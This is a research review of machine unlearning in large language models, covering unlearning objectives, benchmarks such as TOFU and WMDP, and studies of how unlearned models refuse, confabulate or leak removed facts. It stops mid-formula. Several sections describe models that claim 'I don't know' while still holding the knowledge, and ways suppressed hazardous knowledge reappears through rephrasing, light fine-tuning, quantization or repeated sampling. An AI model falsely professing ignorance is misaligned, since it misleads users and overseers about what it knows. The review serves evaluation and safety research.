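# How unlearned language models represent and report the absence of removed knowledge

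## What machine unlearning does and what real ignorance would look like

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops using part of what it learned. In a large language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, the unwanted part may be a set of documents, the facts about one person, or a whole subject area. Developers usually train the finished model a little further, with an objective that works against the unwanted material. The model then answers differently, but it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped stating it. When a user asks about the unwanted material, the model may admit ignorance, make something up or produce nonsense.

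Much of the early interest in unlearning came from privacy law. The European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA give people a right to have their personal data deleted, and a model trained on the web can reproduce such data. Copyright holders have a similar complaint. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recount that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, that the fine was set aside after a court challenge, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. Safety researchers want unlearning because, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark*, users can trick a model out of its trained refusals, but a model can't reveal hazardous knowledge it doesn't have.

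These motives lead to somewhat different goals. A person invoking privacy law wants the influence of particular records removed, while a safety team wants a capability made inaccessible, regardless of which records it came from.

### The forget set, the retain set and the never-taught model

The *forget set* contains the facts or texts that a developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* contains those that the model should handle as before. Suppose the only fact a training corpus contains about Marta Zelinek, an invented novelist, is that she was born in Brno. If the developer wants to remove that fact, it is the forget set, and the retain set is everything else, including facts about other novelists and about Brno.

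The surest way to make a model ignorant of Marta is to train it again from the beginning without her. This gives a *never-taught model*: one trained in the same way but without the forget set, and so the standard for what real absence looks like. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard formally. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of models after unlearning, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$, to equal the distribution that training on the retain set alone would give, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance $\tau$:

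$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance may be between the models' parameters or between their behaviour. Xu and colleagues note that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet the exact standard.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so most deployed models have no counterpart that was never taught the removed material. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created a cheap substitute that researchers can use. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and taught the profiles to existing models by fine-tuning, a short bout of additional training. Because no earlier text mentions these authors, fine-tuning the original model on only some of the profiles produces a model that was never taught the others. Marta is modeled on these profiles,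 which include a birthplace.

Comparisons between models often use log-probabilities. The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 is about −0.7 nats, and a probability of 0.01 is about −4.6 nats. Each decrease of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

Suppose the taught model gives "Brno" a probability of 0.98 (a log-probability of −0.02 nats), and the never-taught model gives it 0.1 (−2.3 nats) because the surname looks Czech. Unlearning that faithfully imitated ignorance would lower the taught model's log-probability for "Brno" to −2.3 nats and no further.

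### What each family of methods rewards

The formulas use $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $F$ and $R$ for the forget and retain sets. Each formula is a loss, a quantity that training is meant to minimize.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Its loss is the log-probability of the unwanted answer:

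$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss keeps improving without limit as the probability of "Brno" falls, so a log-probability of −50 nats scores better than one of −2.3. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a small linear classifier to explain why this damages a model. After the classifier stops predicting the unwanted label, the gradient stays roughly the same size, so the parameters keep moving at a steady rate even though nothing is left to forget. In language models, they saw general usefulness drop quickly to zero and the answers become gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a model repeating "always always" even on retain-set questions.

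**Gradient difference** adds a counterweight, the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This rewards a model for doing badly on Marta and well on everyone else. But the forget term can fall without limit, while the retain term cannot fall below zero. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forget term often dominates in practice.

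**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse one, here the answer to forget, and compares the model with its own state before unlearning, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

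Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its old value. The updates therefore shrink as the model forgets, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. But the loss still reaches its minimum only as the probability of "Brno" approaches zero, and the formula doesn't include the never-taught model's log-probability of −2.3 nats. Both NPO and gradient ascent can therefore lead to *over-suppression*, in which the forgotten answer becomes less probable than in a never-taught model.

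**Representation misdirection (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer on the way from question to answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which credits the method to Li and colleagues, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \big\| M_{\theta}(x_F) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|^2 + \beta\,\big\| M_{\theta}(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R) \big\|^2$$

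Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\theta_0$ is the frozen original model. The first term trains the model to produce a meaningless hidden state when the text concerns the forget set. The second keeps the retain set's hidden states close to their original values. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the changes as falling within a narrow window of layers. The model's output depends on how the later layers process an input unlike those in training.

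**Training on replacement answers** covers two families with one formula. The developer picks an "uninformed" response $\tilde{y}$ and trains the model towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FG}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big]$$

If $\tilde{y}$ is "I do not know the answer", this is "I don't know" training. Maini and colleagues used a hundred such phrasings and added the ordinary loss on the retain set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses "No idea" as the target response. The same formula teaches the model a falsehood if $\tilde{y}$ is a wrong answer such as "Ostrava".

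"Who's Harry Potter", named after the books its inventors first tried it on, is a subtler kind of substitution. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) explains it with the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The developer takes the phrase "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", replaces his name with a little-known one such as Paul Marston, and records the original model's probabilities for the next token. The developer then trains the model to make the same predictions for Wattenbach. Of all these objectives, this one comes closest to copying the behavior of a model that was never taught about Wattenbach, which would guess how the phrase continues.

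Only "I don't know" training explicitly trains the model to say that it does not know. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO specify what the model should not say, RMU specifies a hidden state, and substitution specifies a different answer. Even "I don't know" training has uneven results. *REDaCT* (2026) measured refusal rates of 0.741, 0.125 and 0.424 on three forget sets after such training. The refusal rate is the share of forget-set questions to which a model says it does not know or declines to answer.

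One of the hundred target phrasings that Maini and colleagues used is "That hasn't been included in my training data." This would be true if the model had never been taught the material, but an unlearned model is trained to produce the sentence even though it is false.

### Removal, suppression and obfuscation

Knowing which method was used is not enough to tell whether the fact was removed, suppressed or obfuscated. After *removal*, the model no longer holds the fact in any form that anyone could use or recover. After *suppression*, the model still encodes the fact but no longer gives the answer. *Obfuscation* hides the fact by training in wrong or competing answers, such as "Ostrava" and "Olomouc", while "Brno" remains encoded. All three can look identical to a user who asks once where Marta was born.

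Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" too broadly and should reserve it for making a model match one that was never taught the material. They sort other methods by aim, classing gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, "I don't know" training as refusal, and training on false answers as knowledge editing. They use "obfuscation" in a different sense from the one above, to cover RMU and other methods that scramble hidden states or flatten a model's predictions.

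The dispute over terms stems from a complaint about scoring. Most evaluations count a fact as forgotten when the model fails to reproduce the reference answer. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score, while a model that was never taught the fact may score worse because some of its answers are partly right. A developer who only wants to control outputs, for example to keep dangerous text from users, can fairly reply that not answering is enough, and Yoon and colleagues accept this. They add that rephrasing questions, fine-tuning the model a little more, or just storing its weights at lower precision has brought back supposedly forgotten content.

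Whether a model has lost a fact or suppressed it also matters for honesty. If a model is asked for Marta's birthplace and answers "I don't know," the answer is true if the model has lost the fact, but arguably false if it has suppressed it. Readers can't tell which happened from the transcript alone.

Four test sets recur in this research:

- TOFU uses the invented authors described above, with forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors and a never-taught model for each.
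- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, is a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats, on which guessing scores 25%.
- RWKU, introduced in *RWKU* (2024), targets 200 famous real people with 13,131 probes, more than half of them adversarial attempts to draw the facts out.
- WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, concerns real people with Wikipedia entries.

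RWKU does not include a model that was never taught the material, and WMDP does not correspond to a defined part of the training data that researchers could leave out to train one. A low score on either benchmark is evidence that the knowledge has at least been suppressed, but it cannot show that the model resembles one that never learned it.

TOFU compares the unlearned model with one that was never taught the removed material. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models. They acknowledge that a model reduced to gibberish may pass this test by giving right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so they rely on a separate measure of general usefulness to catch such models.

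### Why a missing fact does not produce "I don't know"

A model never taught about Marta can still continue the sentence "Marta Zelinek was born in". City names follow such words and Czech surnames go with Czech cities, so "Prague" is a likely result. Lacking one fact does not by itself make "I don't know" more probable. The model has to learn that response elsewhere in its training. Otherwise, it may guess or produce a *confabulation*, a fluent invented answer, and a model with little training in conversation may ramble. TOFU probably encourages invented answers, because the never-taught model for the largest forget set was trained on 3,600 questions about obscure authors, nearly all with confident, detailed answers.

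Maini and colleagues tested two models on the author questions before teaching them anything about the authors. They measured ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. After teaching, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. Much of the score before teaching may not reflect any knowledge. For example, the wrong answer "Marta Zelinek was born in Prague" would score 0.83 because it recovers five of the six words in the correct answer.

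Some of the guesses are right, however. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a never-taught TOFU model frequently gave correct answers, including some that seem hard to infer, and suggests that this is possible because the forgotten profiles closely resemble the retained ones. Names may also help a model guess birthplaces, since GPT-4 was instructed to base each name on where the author was born. An unlearned model that answers "Brno" has therefore not been shown to retain the fact. It is more useful to compare how often it and a never-taught model give that answer.

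Unlearned models can answer the same question in very different ways. Kim and colleagues asked several of them how Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, identifies in terms of gender. Her profile describes her as part of the LGBTQ+ community. One model fell into a loop about her being "a name that is not commonly used in many cultures". Another answered that she identifies as female, which is not in the profile. A third answered that "it is not clear".

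Kim and colleagues treat the third answer as the cleanest forgetting. They label the looping model "Gold-standard", which means only that its unlearning used the benchmark's original forget set. That model was not retrained on data that left out the author, and the comparison includes no model that was never taught about her, so it cannot establish which reply is closest to real ignorance. The comparison also covers only one question, with one printed reply per model. Read literally, "it is not clear" is a remark about Hsiao Yun-Hwa rather than a statement that the model lacks the information.

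Under the strict definition, an admission of ignorance can count against a model. Yoon and colleagues agree that never-taught models confabulate, which they regard as an expected effect of missing information, and they judge an unlearned model by whether it behaves the same way. If the never-taught model says "Prague", an unlearned model that says "I don't know where she was born" departs from the standard, though most users would surely prefer that answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which works with models that handle images as well as text, makes admitting ignorance an explicit goal and calls it "honest ignorance". Its method has one objective that lowers the probability of the old answer and another that teaches the model to refuse. The teacher is a copy of the model prompted to act as though it did not know.

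## What unlearned models say when asked open questions

The simplest way to test whether an unlearned model admits ignorance is to ask it about the removed material and count the refusals. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for nine unlearning methods, using the biology part of WMDP as the forget set. Most of their results concern Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. For the test with open-ended questions, they gave each model about 1,200 WMDP questions without the answer options.

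One of the nine methods, IDK+AP, is a form of "I don't know" training. Three others scramble the model's internal processing of the forget set: RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD, which flattens the model's predictions. The other five are versions of gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO.

Gu and colleagues counted refusals with a program that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and for single words such as "sorry" or "unclear". They checked the program against another language model's judgments of 4,000 answers. The program found 90.6% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

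### How often unlearned models admit ignorance

In their example of typical output, the models were asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The RMU model gave a fluent but made-up description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated odd tokens. The RMU model's answer is more dangerous because nothing in it indicates that the description is false, whereas the NPO model is obviously malfunctioning.

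The NPO model also did badly on tasks unrelated to Vioxx. It answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model, and its score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 99% to zero. The RMU model answered 1,597 of the same questions correctly and scored 98.4% on following instructions, so its invented description came from a model that otherwise worked normally.

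The RMU model refused 1.36% of the forget-set questions, and the original model refused 1.85%. Both figures are below the 2.3% false-alarm rate of the program that counted refusals, so they may include few real refusals or none. Gu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to refuse if they were unsure. Models unlearned by scrambling hidden states or by gradient ascent still rarely refused.

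Gu and colleagues did not question a model that was never taught the removed knowledge, and WMDP does not come with one. The refusal rate that real ignorance would produce is therefore unknown and might also be close to 1%, so the RMU model's refusal rate is not enough to conclude that RMU leaves a model unaware of its own ignorance.

The original model's results give a rough hint. With four options to choose from, it got 64.7% of the WMDP questions right. Suppose that it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, getting a quarter of its guesses right:

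$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.647 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.53$$

On this estimate, the original model did not know the answers to about 47% of the questions, yet it refused fewer than 2% of them. The estimate is crude, since recognizing an answer in a list is easier than recalling it, and lacking one fact is different from lacking a whole subject. Still, RMU's refusal rate is about what one would expect if Zephyr had really lost the material.

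### Whether a refusal survives a second question

Gu and colleagues then gave the RMU model some "I don't know" training, which raised its refusal rate to 63.41%. To test whether the refusals were stable, they followed each one by asking the model if it was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". They counted a refusal as stable if the model said "yes" or refused again.

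| Version of Zephyr-7B | Refused at first | Refused in both turns | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. For the model with "I don't know" training, this is 26.17 / 63.41 ≈ 0.41. That model refused about 761 of the 1,200 questions, and about 314 of those refusals survived while 447 did not. The percentages for the original and RMU models are based on about 22 and 16 refusals, so they are much less reliable.

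Gu and colleagues conclude that "I don't know" training produces a shallow habit, in which certain kinds of question trigger certain words. The low survival rate fits this explanation, but the follow-up test has some weaknesses:

- It does not repeat the biology question. A model that replies "no" has withdrawn its claim of ignorance without giving an answer, so the result does not show that 59% of the refusals gave way to forgotten facts. Gu and colleagues report that RMU had already removed the knowledge effectively, in which case the model may have had little to reveal.
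- The examples they print of their training responses decline to discuss the topic, which is different from professing ignorance. A model that has said it can't discuss something may consistently answer "no" when asked whether it is sure that it doesn't know.
- Some models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests, and a model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect stability score. Asking "are you really sure?" after confident answers as well would have exposed this.
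- The printed scoring rules treat a bare "No." as a refusal. In the second turn it means the opposite, so if the program followed the rules literally, the true survival rate is below 41%.

None of this makes the refusals evidence of self-knowledge. A model that stably represents its own ignorance should be able to confirm it when asked, and this one usually did not. With ReVa, the method Gu and colleagues propose instead, the model kept more of its refusals.

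### Refusals that mask knowledge

A model can also refuse to answer while still holding the fact. Gu and colleagues tested this by applying "I don't know" training, without RMU first, to a second model with 8 billion parameters. The refusal rate rose from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice version hardly changed, from 71.09% to 70.70%.

A model that had lost the material could not score 70.70%, even if the wording of the options revealed some answers. So the training taught the model to decline more often but left nearly all its measurable knowledge in place. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge, and it is a clear case of suppression.

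Even the extra refusals did not last. The model maintained only 35.46% of refusals after the follow-up question, so it refused in both turns for about 5.3% of all questions, compared with about 5.6% before training.

The case for masking is strong for the forget set as a whole but weaker for individual refusals. This model refused 15% of the questions and got 29% of the multiple-choice versions wrong, so every refusal could have been an accurate response to a question it would have got wrong. The model must have refused some questions that it also answered correctly only if its refusal rate and multiple-choice accuracy add up to more than 100%. For example, a model that refused 60% of the questions and got 70% right would have to do both on at least 30% of them. Matching refusals to multiple-choice answers question by question would show how many refusals hid a known fact.

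### What Gu and colleagues count as dishonest

The title *Unlearners Can Lie* rests on a definition that the paper sets out itself. A forget-set answer is dishonest, on this definition, if the model does any of the following:

- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge;
- makes up an explanation or a substitute for it;
- expresses uncertainty or refuses, then abandons that position when the user rephrases the question or presses mildly.

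Gu and colleagues apply the last condition only to factual or high-risk questions, since varied answers to a creative request are harmless. Unlike many accounts of lying, the definition covers only what the model outputs and does not require it to believe something other than what it says or to intend to mislead.

This standard conflicts with the strict definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues defend. They would accept "Prague" as Marta Zelinek's birthplace if a model never taught about her made the same guess, while Gu and colleagues would call that answer dishonest. Gu and colleagues also do not count substitution methods such as "Who's Harry Potter" as honest unlearning. Better measurements would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what unlearning should achieve.

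### What invented answers look like

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) describe invented answers in more detail in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method, GUARD-IT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small separate program compares each question with the topics in the forget set. If the question is similar enough to those topics, GUARD-IT rotates the model's hidden state at one layer, away from the direction associated with them. The model processes other questions as usual.

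The forgotten facts therefore remain in the model by design, and turning GUARD-IT off restores the original model. Its answers with GUARD-IT on show what suppression can look like when nothing has been removed. Turani and colleagues print nine such answers and sort them into several types. The answers come from models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each asked three questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors.

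**Plausible substitutes.** When asked how the author writes, the 3-billion-parameter model described him drawing on personal experience, research and visits to places, an invented account that would suit almost any novelist. According to his profile, he begins with characters and setting.

In the profile, the subject's father is a florist and his mother is a game developer. In the 3-billion-parameter model's answer, the mother is a florist and the father is a chef. "Florist" may be a trace of the suppressed fact, but a model trained on many similar profiles could also have produced it without retaining that fact.

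The smallest model gave vague answers. It said that the work of the author's parents had played a significant role in shaping his worldview, but it named neither job. When asked about his writing process, it said that he had been private about his habits. The second answer attributes the missing information to the author, much as "it is not clear" did in the earlier example about Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

One yes-or-no question named two of the author's books and asked whether the author had written others. The correct answer is yes. The smallest model answered no, while the 3-billion-parameter model answered yes but cited a title that does not exist. A test that checked only for "yes" would count the 3-billion-parameter model as remembering.

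The 8-billion-parameter model answered the same question by linking the author to the "Paganism genre", which is unrelated to his profile.

**The right answer.** On the parents' jobs, the 8-billion model simply reproduced the fact.

None of the nine answers includes an admission of ignorance. All are fluent, and a reader without the profile could not pick out the correct one. Nine answers about one author are too few to show how common each type is. Turani and colleagues also do not print a never-taught model's answers alongside them. The vague answers and plausible substitutes could come from real ignorance just as easily as from suppression.

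For comparison, Turani and colleagues kept the program that detects forget-set questions but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. They then computed a forgetting score, based mostly on the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers. For the smallest model and the smallest forget set, the taught model scored 0.07, the never-taught model 0.62 and GUARD-IT 0.68, but the version with the instruction scored only 0.13. Its replies still overlapped heavily with the reference answers, so the model probably ignored the instruction much of the time.

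### Nonsense in answer to harmless questions

When an unlearned model answers a forget-set question with nonsense, we cannot safely infer that the nonsense indicates removed knowledge, as Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) show in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They searched for "knowledge holes", valid questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

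They tested RMU with biology texts from WMDP as the forget set. They tested three other methods on 50 harmful question-and-answer samples:

- NPOGD, which combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set;
- GAKL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's retain-set predictions;
- LLMU, which combines gradient ascent and retain-set training with training on irrelevant answers to the forget-set prompts.

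A language model graded every answer from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

Ko and colleagues made one set of questions by having a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. They then removed any question that the forget set could help to answer. The RMU model got a grade of 1 on 45.7% of the remaining 105 questions. The NPOGD, LLMU and GAKL models got a 1 on 31.7%, 38.5% and 75.2% of 161 questions, respectively. The original models never got a 1.

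The paper's 98.7% failure rate comes from a different set of questions. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a question-writing model, giving it the highest reward when the unlearned model answered a valid question with gibberish. They kept the questions that earned this reward, then filtered out invalid questions, near-duplicates and overlaps with the forget set. For RMU this left 75 questions, and the model failed on 74 of them.

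The 98.7% figure shows that an automated search can find harmless questions the model fails on. It does not estimate how often the model fails on harmless questions, because the search selected these questions for failure. The RMU model changed little on broader tests. Its score fell from 58.5% to 57.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 7.26 to 6.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. The 45.7% figure is better evidence of collateral damage, but it too applies only to questions close to the forget set.

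The models fail in different ways. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The RMU model gave disconnected fragments when asked a general question about how virology relates to other sciences. LLMU more often produced readable sentences on the wrong subject, and answered a question about losing weight with a remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba. On the questions found by the search, graders gave LLMU's answers an average of 2.69 out of 5 for fluency and 1.07 for relevance, while RMU's answers got about 1 for both. LLMU probably behaves this way because it was trained on irrelevant answers, and the effect seems to have spread well beyond the forget set.

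Gu and colleagues also used an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and in their example the model gave a fluent but made-up answer. RMU evidently doesn't produce one characteristic kind of answer, which is unsurprising because it trains the model's hidden state toward a random target.

Most of the damage to answers on harmless questions can occur late in training. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4% of answers to the forget-set prompts were still harmful, and only 0.6% of answers to nearby harmless questions failed (a grade of 1). By step 740, none of the answers to the forget-set prompts were harmful, but 38.5% of answers to the harmless questions failed.

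A model with a knowledge hole may still contain the missing knowledge. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model to match the original model's predictions on the harmless questions they had found. This eliminated the grades of 1 on those questions but raised the share of harmful answers to forget-set prompts from zero to 90%. The model could hardly have relearned the harmful material from harmless questions, so LLMU had probably suppressed much of it rather than removed it.

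### Answers that reappear under repeated sampling

Many evaluations of unlearning look at one reply per question, and often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chat systems usually sample from the probabilities instead, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask how much of the forgotten material appears in the most revealing of $k$ replies. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully reply $j$ gives the forgotten answer, their measure is

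$$\mathrm{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

If each reply is either right or wrong, and right with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A single check will usually miss an answer that appears in 2% of replies, but the answer has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies. The model can reproduce even a long forgotten answer in full, because once it samples the first token, the following tokens may become very likely.

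Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 replies to each question about the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and sampled from its full range of predictions. A second model judged whether each reply implied the reference answer. Their results include:

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
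| Never-taught | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two nested problems. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

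Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the rising scores as evidence that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the never-taught model's score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, although it has no knowledge of these authors to leak. Its score rises because more tries give it more chances to guess correctly. If a never-taught model gives "Brno" a probability of 0.1 as Marta Zelinek's birthplace, it has a 65% chance of giving that answer at least once in ten tries. The judging model's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly accepted 1% of replies, it would accept at least one reply out of 128 about 72% of the time.

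The excess over the never-taught model is therefore the better measure of residual knowledge. For NPO, this excess is 0.037 with one reply and 0.123 with 128. Repeated sampling reveals some residual knowledge that a single reply mostly misses, but far less than the raw score of 0.745 suggests. Gradient difference has a larger excess, 0.213 with 128 replies, and closes only about a fifth of the gap between the original and never-taught models.

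Individual answers show the same difficulty. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, and the right answer is Moshe Ben-David. The most revealing of the never-taught model's 128 replies was "Amos Golan", an invented name. With sampling restricted to the most probable tokens, the most revealing reply from the model unlearned with NPO was also "Amos Golan". When Reisizadeh and colleagues lifted the restriction, the NPO model produced "Moshe Ben-David".

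BLUR-NPO answered "Yitzhak Ben-David" and then "Yossi Ben-David" under the same two settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues count both answers as successful forgetting, even though the surname is correct. The model may have retained part of the fact, or it may have guessed a common Israeli surname.

A correct guess can look like a leak. In one example, the question was which bus route number will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never seen the news article the question was based on gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 replies. Bus companies often choose a similar number, so 669 is not hard to guess.

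Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. When the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 20% of the probability, TOFU leakage stayed nearly flat as the number of replies grew, even at a high temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more likely). An evaluation that uses greedy decoding or tightly restricted sampling can therefore miss a suppressed answer that users of a less restricted system would eventually see.

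A low leakage score does not guarantee good unlearning either. On WMDP, NPO scored zero for free-form answers because the model wrote gibberish. RULE avoids such a collapse, at least on the retain set, where it scores slightly better than the original model. Yet with 128 replies per question, it gives the forgotten answer to only 4% of the questions, compared with 62% for the never-taught model. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat a score near zero as the goal, which makes sense for a developer who wants the answer never to appear. But 4% is far too low if the goal is to match the never-taught model. Unless RULE's replies to these questions are mostly empty or broken, the model is avoiding correct guesses that an ignorant model would often make.

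## What yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions show

An open question tests whether a model produces the forgotten answer, while a closed question supplies the answer and tests whether the model recognizes it. Suppose unlearning has taught a model to avoid the word "Brno" after Marta Zelinek's name. Because the training made "Brno" less probable without changing the probability of "yes" or "B", the model may still say yes when a user asks if she was born in Brno, or pick option B when that option is "Brno".

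Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured this effect with questions about 200 famous people. They recorded the average probability that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave to the right answer:

| Form of question | Before unlearning | After "I don't know" training | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 46.1% | 19.3% | 26.5% |
| Open, answer spelled letter by letter | 42.5% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
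| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 51.1% | 39.5% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% | 57.2% |

The first two rows cover the same facts, as do the last two. Training the model to say "I don't know" cut the probability of the correct answer to open questions by 58%, but by only 19% when the model had to spell the answer out, which uses different tokens. On multiple-choice questions, the probability fell by less than 6%. A model guessing among four options would still give the correct one a 25% probability, so the training produced about 9% of the drop that complete ignorance would cause.

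Closed questions sometimes reveal less than open ones. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports more apparent forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in questions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested Llama 3 on WMDP and got multiple-choice scores of 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, both close to guessing. In free text, the NPO model gave an answer that implied the right one on 2% of questions and the RMU model on 16%, compared with 70% before unlearning. Some of the 16% may be guesses, but the multiple-choice scores did not show this difference between the two models.

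Even the order of the options can affect whether an unlearned model answers correctly. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. In one experiment, the models learned each question with its options in several orders, and unlearning then used only the original order. Of the forget-set questions that an unlearned model got wrong in that order, it got 25% right in every other order tested. The figure for a never-taught model was 6%, so guessing explains little of the 25%. On a second set of questions, the two figures were close, at 9% and 7%.

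Few studies include a model that was never taught the removed facts, and most treat random guessing as the standard for ignorance. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show why this can mislead. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions left out of that training. The profiles evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so a score above the 25% expected from random guessing does not prove that a model has kept a fact.

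Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. An evaluator can take the most probable option letter as the model's choice, or score the answer the model writes. After an attack meant to restore unlearned knowledge, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions with the first rule and 26.3% with the second.

### Defining unlearning by uncertainty

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use closed questions to distinguish removal from obfuscation. Their definition rests on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

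$$H_\theta(Y) = -\sum_{y} P_\theta(y)\,\ln P_\theta(y)$$

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of one answer and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. The maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for two possible answers and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats for five.

Let $X$ be the subject (Marta), $R$ the relation (born in), $D$ the training data and $F$ the fact. Sun and colleagues count the fact as unlearned if

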